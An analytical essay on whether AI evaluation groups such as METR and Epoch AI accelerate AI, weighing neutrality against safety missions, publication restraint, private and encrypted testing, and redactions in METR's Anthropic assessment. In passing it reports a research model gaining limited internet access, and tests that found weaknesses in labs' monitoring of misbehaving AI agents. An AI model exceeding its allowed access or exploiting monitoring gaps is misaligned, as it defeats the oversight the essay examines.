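Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered "no idea". He agreed that any good strategy probably requires people to see what AI can do, but he thought evaluations might miss the real dangers and give a false sense of security. Even an accurate warning might be useless, because he knew of no workable plan for acting on it. He expected developers either to continue until disaster or to recognize the danger, slow down drastically and find another approach. He would have preferred people to work on hard limits to AI's abilities right away. He wrote that evaluations could help set and enforce such limits, but he didn't expect that to be their main use.

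The worry about false security looks reasonable. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some testers now had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Finding nothing dangerous in a few days is much weaker evidence that a model is safe than finding nothing in a month.

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, both times briefly. In August, about a month after the Hugging Face break-in, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. There is no public sign that a benchmark score or a forecast prompted either pause. When Anthropic said in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, it didn't announce a pause.

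Some critics doubted that measurements alone would change what AI companies or lawmakers do. One, replying to Thomas Kwa in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, wrote that no measurement of AI improving itself would make OpenAI decide not to race. The critic thought OpenAI's own safety thresholds had made little difference until a public incident forced the company to react, and that a respected measure of self-improvement would mainly help it raise money. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, quoted in *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*, argued that lawmakers know too little about AI to draw conclusions from results alone, so findings had to come with recommended policies and ways to enforce them. Jim Babcock replied that experts also need evaluations to understand the situation.

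However, the pauses count against the most pessimistic version of Soares's view, because they show that a leading lab can stop training and start again. That makes a planned slowdown easier to imagine than it was in 2023. OpenAI's proposal for limits based on perplexity would use measurement roughly as Soares wanted, though it does not yet bind any lab.

Suppose Christiano's ratio applies only if decision-makers act on what they learn, so the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times the harms if they act and zero if they don't. Sharing is then worthwhile if the chance that they act is higher than 10% to 20%. Christiano had probably already allowed for some inaction, in which case an even lower chance would be enough. Someone can therefore be quite pessimistic about whether governments and labs will act and still favor publication, unless they also think Christiano badly underestimated the acceleration.

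### Changes of mind since 2023

Nobody seems to have repeated Cotra's survey, although the field has grown and AI has changed a lot. Other surveys have asked related questions. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment work that might advance AI's abilities. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* describes a 2026 panel of 14 researchers, who considered how useful benchmarks remain as models get better at recognizing tests. Neither asked whether measuring AI speeds it up too much. A new survey would be more useful if it were anonymous, included government officials and people who oppose the labs, and asked separately how much acceleration respondents expect and how likely anyone is to act on the results.

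Cotra, now at METR, argued in 2026 for more open evidence, but at least one person who worked on evaluations has become more worried. In *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore*, an essay from June 2026, a researcher who wrote one of the tasks in METR's suite reports being "less proud" of that work now. The researcher looked at who had used the time-horizon chart and found that the most prominent articles citing it didn't emphasize safety more than other writing about AI did. Sequoia had used the chart to promote bets on AI agents, and an OpenAI employee had written that the world's stock markets depended on it. Ordinary people, meanwhile, could already learn roughly what AI could do by using it. The researcher concluded, with some uncertainty, that the chart increases existential risk.

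Although the essay criticizes some measurement, it praises METR's tests of how well people can monitor a model, because they imply that models should be easier to monitor. A lab that treats such a test as a target may make its model safer, whereas training toward a longer time horizon makes the model more capable.

The researcher's evidence comes from a few articles. A commenter on the forum copy of *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* pointed out that the chart can't have affected models released before it, and added that it had helped the AI Futures Project forecast when AI might become dangerous.

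A METR employee, speaking personally, answered similar criticism differently. The employee wrote that any popular measure will create some hype when people are already excited about AI, but that the project's overall effect was still "highly net positive". The employee argued that AI companies already believed in recursive self-improvement and were aiming for it, while the public didn't believe in it. This resembles Christiano's argument that outsiders learn the most.

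## Neutral information provider or safety organization

People outside the AI labs have the most to learn from a monitoring organization, but they won't learn much if they distrust it. Some monitors try to earn trust by taking no side on whether AI development should slow down, while others openly exist to reduce AI risks. The choice also affects the risk of backfire, because an organization that takes no side has less reason to withhold a result that might speed up AI development.

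### The two models

| | Neutral information provider | Safety organization |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Skilled people, whatever they think of AI risk | Skilled people who worry about AI risk |
| Questions | Whatever most improves understanding of AI | Whatever most helps people avoid a disaster |
| Clients | Anyone making important decisions, including labs and investors | Mainly those who can reduce the risk |
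| Publication | Everything, by default | Results whose benefit to safety exceeds the harm from acceleration |
| Advocacy | Estimates of what a policy would do | Recommendations |

Real organizations mix the two. Epoch AI, which describes its work as "neutral to any specific agenda", is closest to the neutral model. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said in a 2025 statement that Epoch makes no official policy recommendations, though its staff may give their own opinions. It might estimate how many developers a compute threshold would cover, and add that legislators who want to cover only a few will have to raise the threshold. It prefers clients who make important decisions about AI, especially governments, and projects whose results it can publish. It was wary of testing models for labs before release because a confidentiality agreement could stop it from sharing what it learned.

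Epoch first described itself a little differently, saying in its founding announcement that it worked "to support AI strategy" and collaborated closely with Open Philanthropy. On the forum where this appeared, AI strategy usually meant planning for the dangers of powerful AI. A donor could easily have read the announcement as a promise to reduce risk, though it didn't say that. An earlier list of commitments, in Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, named policymakers, scientists and institutions as the people its research should help. The current list ranges "from governments to entrepreneurs".

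Sevilla, who on balance supports faster AI development, wrote on X in April 2025 that he saw a 15% chance of AI turning out bad for humans, and gave 2045 as his median date for nearly full automation. He worried less about a violent AI takeover than about a few people gaining too much power, or humanity gradually losing influence. He opposed export controls and treating AI as a military technology. He also wrote that it wasn't his place to decide alone how much risk the world should accept.

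METR's purpose is safety, and it publishes evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", but it also says that accuracy and impartiality are its highest priority when it assesses companies. Its mission is supposed to determine what it studies without affecting what it finds. Besides measuring AI abilities, METR prototyped a way for developers to tie their safeguards to those measurements, and many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. Its technical staff includes Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, who both came from organizations concerned about AI risk.

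The AI Futures Project has moved furthest toward advocacy. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal was predictive accuracy and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, but the project's *AI 2040* is explicitly "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, the project's research lead, told Axios that he wanted the development of superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The project says Larsen previously founded an AI safety advocacy group, and its earlier website already described Kokotajlo as overseeing "research and policy recommendations".

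The Forecasting Research Institute falls somewhere between a neutral information provider and a safety organization. Its *About FRI* describes conditional forecasts meant to identify the most promising policies, for example for reducing nuclear risk. The institute also runs adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree about AI work together to find out why. Its main donor, Open Philanthropy, has a clearer safety purpose and gave its grant partly to improve estimates of existential risk and to identify early warning signs.

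Commercial trackers such as SemiAnalysis are neutral in a different way, because they have little reason to campaign or to consider whether their data speed up AI development.

### Whether readers discount an advocate's findings

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is improving dangerously fast. A neutral organization would report danger 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not, so a report of danger should raise the reader's estimate to 50%. The reader expects a safety organization to report danger 95% of the time if it is real and 60% of the time if it is not, so the same report from that organization should raise the estimate only to about 28%.

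A *reassuring* report should lower the estimate to about 6% if it comes from the neutral organization, but to 3% if it comes from the safety organization, which had a reason to report the opposite. METR's finding that AI tools slowed experienced developers down may have been more convincing for this reason. But a reputation for advocacy does the most damage when a safety organization warns of danger, which is when it most needs people to believe it.

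Experiments in other fields suggest that the damage depends on the kind of advocacy. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Jiuyun Zhang ran an experiment with about 4,000 Americans, telling some of them that the scientific journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal less and were much less likely to request its articles about COVID-19, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed.

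*Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher, Myers and colleagues, 2017) found less harm. More than 1,200 Americans read social media posts by a fictional climate scientist. They found him about as credible when he called for action on climate change as when he only described the evidence, but less credible when he recommended more nuclear power plants. A monitor that calls for slower AI development is probably more like this scientist than like a journal endorsing a candidate, at least until one political party adopts the cause. Both studies measured trust in a source, but neither tested whether people believed a forecast.

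The reception of *AI 2027* is at best weak evidence about whether appearing to advocate hurts a forecast. The scenario reached a large audience, but some readers objected that it looked like advocacy. One called it an advocacy document, arguing that the green button for the good ending and the red button for the bad one encourage readers to favor the government measures in the good ending. Another critic thought the scenario shared too many of OpenAI's assumptions, even though Kokotajlo had left the company over safety. Different readers thus suspected the same text of serving the safety movement and a leading lab.

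The title of AI 2027 caused a separate problem. A critic whom the team had interviewed early in the project complained that the title sacrificed their credibility once 2027 came. One author replied that they would probably have changed it if the critic had told them. Kokotajlo later explained to Lawfare that the scenario was a forecast in the sense that each step was their best guess at what would most likely happen next. Even if every guess is good, the whole story is unlikely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, there is only an 11% chance that all ten happen. A reader who took the story as a single prediction may decide in 2027 that it failed and distrust the project's next warning, even if they never thought of the story as advocacy.

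Other critics attacked the forecasting model itself. One found several mistakes, and the authors agreed to fix most of them and paid him $500, but they didn't think his criticism overturned their main conclusions. Readers can reject a forecast because they distrust the authors' motives or because they doubt the methods, and the two reasons are hard to separate. *AI 2040* offers a better chance to measure how recommending a policy affects trust, because the project had openly recommended one by the time it published its November forecast. A survey could have asked the same people how much they trusted the project's forecasts before and after the recommendation, but nobody seems to have run one.

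### The case for a safety mission

Even an organization with no agenda has to decide what to measure. In Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model did this by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. People who want to restrict such models can use this finding. Epoch could instead have measured how many flaws the same model helps programmers fix, which would have helped people who oppose restrictions.

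The same newsletter announced a data tool showing that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A supporter of export controls could cite these figures as a sign that the controls work. Sevilla opposes such controls, so the release is some evidence that his opinions don't determine what Epoch publishes, but it can't show whether his opinions affect which projects Epoch starts.

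A safety organization also chooses its questions selectively, but readers know which way it leans and can allow for that. With a neutral organization, readers may not try to work out the direction of the selection, which they would have to do themselves.

Donors' expectations are another reason for a safety mission. Some of Epoch's early supporters gave money to reduce risk, and a few felt misled when staff left to found Mechanize. But donors can fund specific projects without the whole organization sharing their goal. One critic of Epoch said he might donate if he were sure enough which projects his money would fund. A grant for a particular dataset could provide that assurance, though it would also free other money for projects the donor dislikes.

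A neutral body may also have no grounds for withholding a harmful result. Epoch's stated test is whether a project's primary purpose is to improve public understanding, so speeding up AI doesn't count against a project. Epoch could still refuse to publish a working attack on a browser, because people on every side of the AI debate would consider that harmful. But if it withheld a cheap new training method on the grounds that faster AI is bad, it would be taking a side. METR could withhold the method by citing its mission. This difference would matter most for a result that drew attention to a neglected method.

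The neutral model also assumes that better information leads to better decisions. A reader of the forum copy of Epoch AI's statement doubted this, pointing to Mechanize's founders, who knew far more about AI than most people and had, in the reader's opinion, made a terrible decision. Information helps people pursue their own goals, so publishing it makes the world safer only if enough of the people who use it want a safer world. Organizations with a safety mission face the same problem, because METR's charts reach investors too.

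### How public bodies protect trust

The US Congressional Budget Office addresses the same problem by making no policy recommendations. Congress created it in 1974 to estimate the effects of budgets and bills. It must estimate the cost of almost every bill that a full committee approves, so it has less freedom than Epoch to choose its questions. This removes much of the suspicion that it chooses only questions that suit it.

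The office has contradicted the party that chose its director. In 1994, under Robert Reischauer, whom Democratic leaders had appointed, it estimated that President Clinton's health plan would increase the deficit in its early years, although the White House had promised savings. In 2017, under a director chosen by Republicans, it estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. Some Republicans then tried to abolish 89 of the office's jobs, but the House voted this down. Public funding didn't shield the office from pressure, but it survived because enough members of both parties wanted a shared set of numbers.

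Epoch has no such mandate, but it could copy part of the arrangement by letting a panel choose some of its questions. The panel would have to include both people who want faster AI and people who want a pause, or its choices would reassure only one side.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change shows that an organization can be created in response to a danger and still avoid advocacy. The United Nations' environmental and weather agencies founded it in 1988 to assess climate change, and it aims to inform policy without prescribing it. Governments fund the panel, and unpaid scientists write its reports. Government delegates approve the summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for a government to reject the findings later. After the panel's 2007 report wrongly warned that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, governments commissioned an outside review, and the panel adopted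 a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011.

This process would be far too slow for AI. The panel completed one full assessment in 2014 and the next in 2023. The International AI Safety Report, led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, adapts the model by publishing about once a year, and it also avoids recommending particular policies. The climate panel's restraint doesn't guarantee that people will believe its findings, and Americans still disagree about climate change largely along party lines.

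A government can also publish scenarios without endorsing a policy. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help British policymakers plan, includes the words "This is not a statement of policy" near the top. *AI 2027* had a similar disclaimer, but readers had less reason to accept it from people who had publicly criticized a lab and later proposed a treaty.

### Open disagreement with limits on conduct

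After Mechanize's launch, Chris Leong suggested a compromise in which a monitoring organization could hire people with any view of AI risk, as long as they accepted limits on how they used what they learned. For example, staff could argue freely about timelines but would agree not to use confidential information for a start-up.

Such limits could still put off some unworried applicants, but they would bias the forecast less than hiring only worried people would. In the earlier example of six worried and four unworried forecasters, losing two of the unworried ones would move the average date from 2034 to 2032.5, a bias of 1.5 years instead of four.

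People with very different forecasts can agree about what should happen. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a November conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Erdil thought there was about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo thought the chance was more than 50%. Both said that even a 20% chance warranted a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty would be necessary.

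Such agreement doesn't settle how a forecaster should behave, since Kokotajlo presumably wouldn't have helped found Mechanize. Almost everyone could accept a narrow rule against using confidential data, but there is no evidence that Mechanize depended on any, so the rule probably wouldn't have stopped it. A broader rule would have banned work that the founders considered good for the world.

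## Publication restraint and other safeguards

A rule against misusing confidential data covers only a small part of what a monitoring organization knows, and most of the organization's influence comes from what it publishes. Many other safeguards against backfire limit what it publishes. The rest concern who funds the organization and where its staff may work next.

### What a monitor can hold back

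Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, list four kinds of information that can do harm when researchers test AI for dangerous abilities:

- Results can reveal that something is possible. Some people say that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it could work.
- Methods for drawing out an ability, such as clever prompts or extra training, may work on similar models too. Shevlane and colleagues advise particular caution with methods that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experiments to find.
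- Datasets of test tasks can serve as training data.
- Trained models are a hazard if researchers made them dangerous on purpose in order to study them. The more original work of this kind resembles "gain-of-function" research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new abilities.

Monitors seldom train dangerous models, so they mostly have to decide whether to withhold tasks, methods and results. Tasks are the easiest to withhold, because a regulator can use a time horizon without reading the tasks behind it. The case for withholding methods is less clear. METR publishes the agents it uses for testing, but keeps a secret copy of the code for each test of an unreleased model. Results are the hardest to withhold, because governments and the public need the same numbers that investors and rivals react to.

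### Private tests

Private test items stop developers from training on a test, by accident or on purpose. Shevlane and colleagues compare deliberate training on a safety test to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. METR keeps most of its tasks private, and Epoch AI withheld some FrontierMath problems from OpenAI. But a lab can still train on similar tasks of its own, so private items do little to stop labs from treating a benchmark as a target.

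A hold-out set also has to be large to expose cheating. Suppose a model solves about half of a benchmark, and the maker compares its scores on n public and n private problems. The standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n).

With 200 problems in each group, the standard error of the difference between groups is 5 percentage points, so a 10-point gap would be noticeable. At the fees Epoch reportedly paid for FrontierMath, 200 private problems would cost $60,000 to $200,000, excluding review.

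Running a private test can reveal its questions to the lab, because the model has to read them and the lab can record them. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, a nonprofit that develops ways to audit AI, and Google DeepMind tried a method that kept the questions hidden from Google without giving AVERI the weights of Google's Gemini model. Both sides first approved the testing code. AVERI's encrypted questions and the weights then went into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner can't look into, and the hardware supplied proof of which code it was running. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

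AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither organization published a safety score for Gemini. The technique doesn't require confidentiality, and a monitor could use it for a public benchmark. But a lab has more reason to agree to a difficult audit if it controls who sees the result.

### Delays, thresholds and averages

Delaying a publication helps if the information loses its value to rivals faster than to legislators. Suppose that its value to a reader halves every h months. After a delay of D months, the share of the value that remains is

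2^(−D/h).

If a finding's usefulness halves every three months for rival labs and every two years for legislators, waiting six months to publish removes 75% of the harm and only 16% of the benefit. But if the finding is an urgent warning, its usefulness to legislators may also halve every three months, and the delay would then remove 75% of the benefit too.

Someone else may also publish a finding while an organization is withholding it. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and released the model in stages over nine months. By August two graduate students at Brown University had trained their own version with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and put it online. Delay works better for findings that depend on private access, because others can't easily reproduce them.

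Shevlane and colleagues suggest another way to avoid alarming competitors. Labs would tell each other promptly about alignment problems, but before a model's release they would report its dangerous abilities only if these passed high thresholds. This would tell rivals less about how far behind they were, but it would also tell readers less about how close a lab was to danger. Anthropic's August risk report had this drawback, since its public version didn't show how close the company was to its own threshold.

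A monitor can instead publish only averages. A lab can see from a single index that its model is weak but not where, so the index is a poor guide to what to train next. However, outsiders need results for individual tasks to check a monitor's work. Fithian's reanalysis of METR's time horizons would have been impossible with averages alone.

### Access for some readers only

In June 2025 METR published a note on what AI companies should disclose about risk. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, the options included sharing information only with government bodies, with outside researchers or through trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledged that fuller disclosure could leak competitive information. Fuller disclosure could also discourage companies from looking for risks they would then have to report.

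Tiered access can keep a finding from investors and rival labs while sharing it in full with some decision-makers. But a legislator who has read a secret report can't use it to persuade colleagues who haven't. Governments may also be racing one another, and an official who reads in confidence that a domestic lab is pulling ahead may push it to go faster. Restricted information is also valuable to traders, so a monitoring organization that gives a few people early access has to trust all of them not to trade on it.

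Keeping secrets takes a lot of work. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organization. At the strictest level, only the researchers testing an unreleased model know which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda" even among themselves. New employees practice answering sensitive questions in mock conversations.

METR also warns its staff about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge, and tells them not to comment on labs based on non-public information. Even saying that METR doesn't have access to a model can help a listener work out which models it does have access to. These rules protect the labs' secrets, but they also keep some of the people who know most about AI progress from telling the public everything that informs their forecasts.

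Holding secrets also gives attackers a reason to target a monitor. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

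### Review before publication and earlier secrecy policies

Monitors can also ask others to review a finding before publishing it. One reason is the unilateralist's curse, in which several organizations could each publish the same finding and the one that most underestimates the harm is the most likely to do so.

Withholding publications can itself alert others to secret work, as it did with nuclear fission. In early 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues abroad to keep their fission results secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. The next year American journals began referring fission papers to a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit, which asked authors to hold back sensitive ones. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in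 April 1942 to urge a Soviet program.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted a much broader secrecy policy. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them. He was concerned that some of the work might speed up AI, and he didn't want researchers to worry about this whenever they had an idea. Two years later MIRI reported that the main research effort had largely failed. By 2024 it had made public communication and policy its priority, which require openness.

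Secrecy may have made MIRI's research harder. Jessica Taylor, who worked there until 2017, wrote that staff had been told not to ask colleagues what they were working on, because a colleague might then have to reveal that a project was secret. But MIRI was attempting something very difficult and might have failed without the secrecy too.

In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published its own policy, which sorted projects into secret, private and public, mainly to avoid helping others build AGI. The next year, critics writing under the name Omega judged Conjecture's published research to be weak. Outsiders could not tell whether the unpublished work was better or whether withholding it had slowed anyone's work on AGI, and donors to secretive organizations have to take both on trust.

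Both organizations worried about ideas that could directly help someone build AI. A monitor's main product is information for the public, so secrecy by default would defeat its purpose. Reviewing only the few findings that might greatly help builders, such as evidence that a cheap and neglected method works, would interfere with that purpose much less. Epoch AI, METR and the AI Futures Project have no common standing body to which they submit such findings.

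### Money, conflicts of interest and staff moves

METR refuses money from labs and donations made at the direction of frontier lab employees, including gifts that pass through a charity. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than Epoch AI's largest donor has given Epoch in over four years. Refusing lab money therefore doesn't have to keep a monitoring organization small, at least while donors are worried about AI. The policy may cost METR more in lost donations if Anthropic's public offering leaves many of its employees with fortunes to give away.

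Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, takes the opposite approach in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and recuses staff who have a financial interest in them. Companies already pay their own auditors, and this has sometimes gone badly. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid the company's debts.

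These payment rules affect acceleration only indirectly. They make a monitor less likely to build what one lab wants or sell that lab exclusive access, but anyone can still read what the monitor publishes. Telling contributors who the funders are, as Epoch AI promised to do after FrontierMath, has a similarly limited effect. Contributors can then refuse to work for a lab, but the monitor may lose some good contributors as a result, and the lab can hire others.

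METR also depends on the labs for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, but that the company gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to stay out of the audit.

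*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. A person could reasonably suspect METR of being too friendly to Anthropic or too eager to find danger. The field is small, and excluding everyone with friends in a lab or in the AI safety movement would leave few qualified evaluators. METR instead tries to mitigate conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain, as it did with the team member who had discussed a job at Anthropic.

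Evaluation organizations have begun to write common rules. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the rules of one group of them, the AI Evaluator Forum. He argues that the forum's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator's sister works at the company the evaluator is assessing and offers him a job there at four times his salary. The rules also can't stop a company from influencing an evaluation through the prospect of future access, and they let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

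The concern about donors applies to METR, which receives money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. There is no sign that Tallinn influenced METR's findings, but readers who see only the fund's name might not realize that its main donor is a major investor in Anthropic.

Limits on staff moves could address the job offers directly. Since 2002, US law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if a member of its audit team takes one of the company's top financial posts. A monitor could similarly forbid staff to discuss jobs with a lab while they are assessing it and for some months afterwards. A broader ban on working for labs would put off good applicants, and it would be hard to enforce in California, where METR is based and the law voids most agreements not to compete. A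 former employee who waits a year also still has the skills the lab wants.

### How METR published its assessment of Anthropic

METR's terms with companies changed during 2026. Early that year it ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came with a statement that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

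Anthropic had more control over another review, which METR published on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto publication and redact any part, though it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after hearing from Anthropic, including some to its methods, but kept all of its conclusions. The reviewers had begun the work before Anthropic announced closer access for METR, and they expected different terms in future.

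A company's veto over publication can mislead readers even if each published review is honest. Suppose half of an evaluator's reviews are unfavorable and companies block half of those. Only a third of the published reviews will then be unfavorable, and readers cannot tell that any were blocked.

METR set out new terms on October 14. Under the terms of the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic announced the closer access the next day. It wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially, and that they would share evidence as well as reasoned conclusions. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

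Anthropic made extensive use of its right to redact. METR stated at the top of the November 5 assessment that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they were meant to hide.

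METR published its shorter review of Anthropic's August risk report on the same day and under the same terms. The review described every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions.

The redactions probably made it harder for other labs to copy how Anthropic uses AI in its research. But the assessment still disclosed that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is the part most likely to frighten a rival. If the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it could work, the assessment revealed the equivalent secret about AI research. Legislators needed that conclusion, and METR couldn't have told them publicly without also telling Google and OpenAI.

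Anthropic would also have wanted to remove much of the same information to protect its lead. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted text would have sped up other developers and how much was only commercially sensitive. An independent reader, perhaps from a government, could check if given access to the full text. METR had a similar role, but it only reported Anthropic's explanation for the redactions.

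Losing the redacted evidence mattered more because that evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to combine them. Outside experts might have interpreted the evidence differently. One such expert, Tadepalli, had to make his case about compute for experiments without most of the internal evidence.

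### Cotra's case for open evidence

Six weeks earlier, in a personal essay from September titled *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued for publishing as much evidence as possible. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about safety are mostly too vague to verify. She therefore thinks outside investigators should spend less effort on auditing those claims and more on producing new evidence. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

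She expects this to help in three ways. First, it would let companies learn about their competitors' safety practices in enough detail to try them. Lab researchers already read one another's papers and risk reports for this purpose, since sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. But they often find too little in them to be useful.

Open evidence would also bring in scientists outside the companies. They have as much to lose from a catastrophe as lab employees do but much less to gain from speed, so Cotra expects standards written with their help to balance speed and safety very differently.

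Finally, outsiders could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a company can choose a friendly evaluator without being caught. Anthropic's redactions reduced this benefit the most, because they removed most of the evidence that had persuaded METR. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

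The main objection to such openness is that it leaks research directions to competitors, and Cotra's first benefit depends on competitors learning from what they read. A company that studies how a rival trains its model to be safe may also learn how to make its own model more useful. This happened with training on human judgments, the safety technique behind ChatGPT. Evidence about how AI speeds up research is even harder to publish safely, because a description of what works is close to a set of instructions.

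Evidence about monitoring carries less of this risk. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks testing how well Anthropic could detect misbehavior by its own AI agents, and METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. Other labs can use such findings to look for the same weaknesses but learn little from them about making a model more capable. A monitor should still wait to publish a vulnerability until the lab has fixed it, since an attacker or a misbehaving agent could exploit it. Cotra's argument is therefore much stronger for evidence about safeguards than for evidence about research speed.

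The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan would remove the conflict by making all AI research open under an agreement between the United States and China. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the proposal. Roughly speaking, anyone could see whatever any AI researcher could see, including training code and designs, and could run the same experiments. Labs would have no research secrets left to leak. If one side disliked what the other was doing, they would discuss it and perhaps ban it. But without an enforceable limit on how fast anyone may develop AI, the same openness would give every developer the best known methods at once.

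### Which routes the safeguards block

"No" in the last column marks a route that none of these safeguards blocks once a monitor has published its findings.

| Route to acceleration | Most relevant safeguards | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train on the test itself | Private items, encrypted testing | Mostly |
| Developers write similar tasks | Averages instead of task scores | No |
| One lab buys exclusive access or influence | Refusal of lab payment, disclosure of funders, conflict-of-interest rules | Partly, since monitors still need access |
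| Rivals copy a lab's methods | Redaction, tiered access, review before publication | Mostly |
| Rivals hurry because a lab is ahead | Thresholds instead of scores, delay | Partly |
| Investors respond to a trend or forecast | Delay, which only postpones the response | No |
| Readers decide to build AI or found a lab | None | No |
| Staff take confidential data to a developer | Codenames, siloing, conflict-of-interest rules | Mostly |
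| Staff take general skills to a developer | Waiting periods, which only postpone the move | No |
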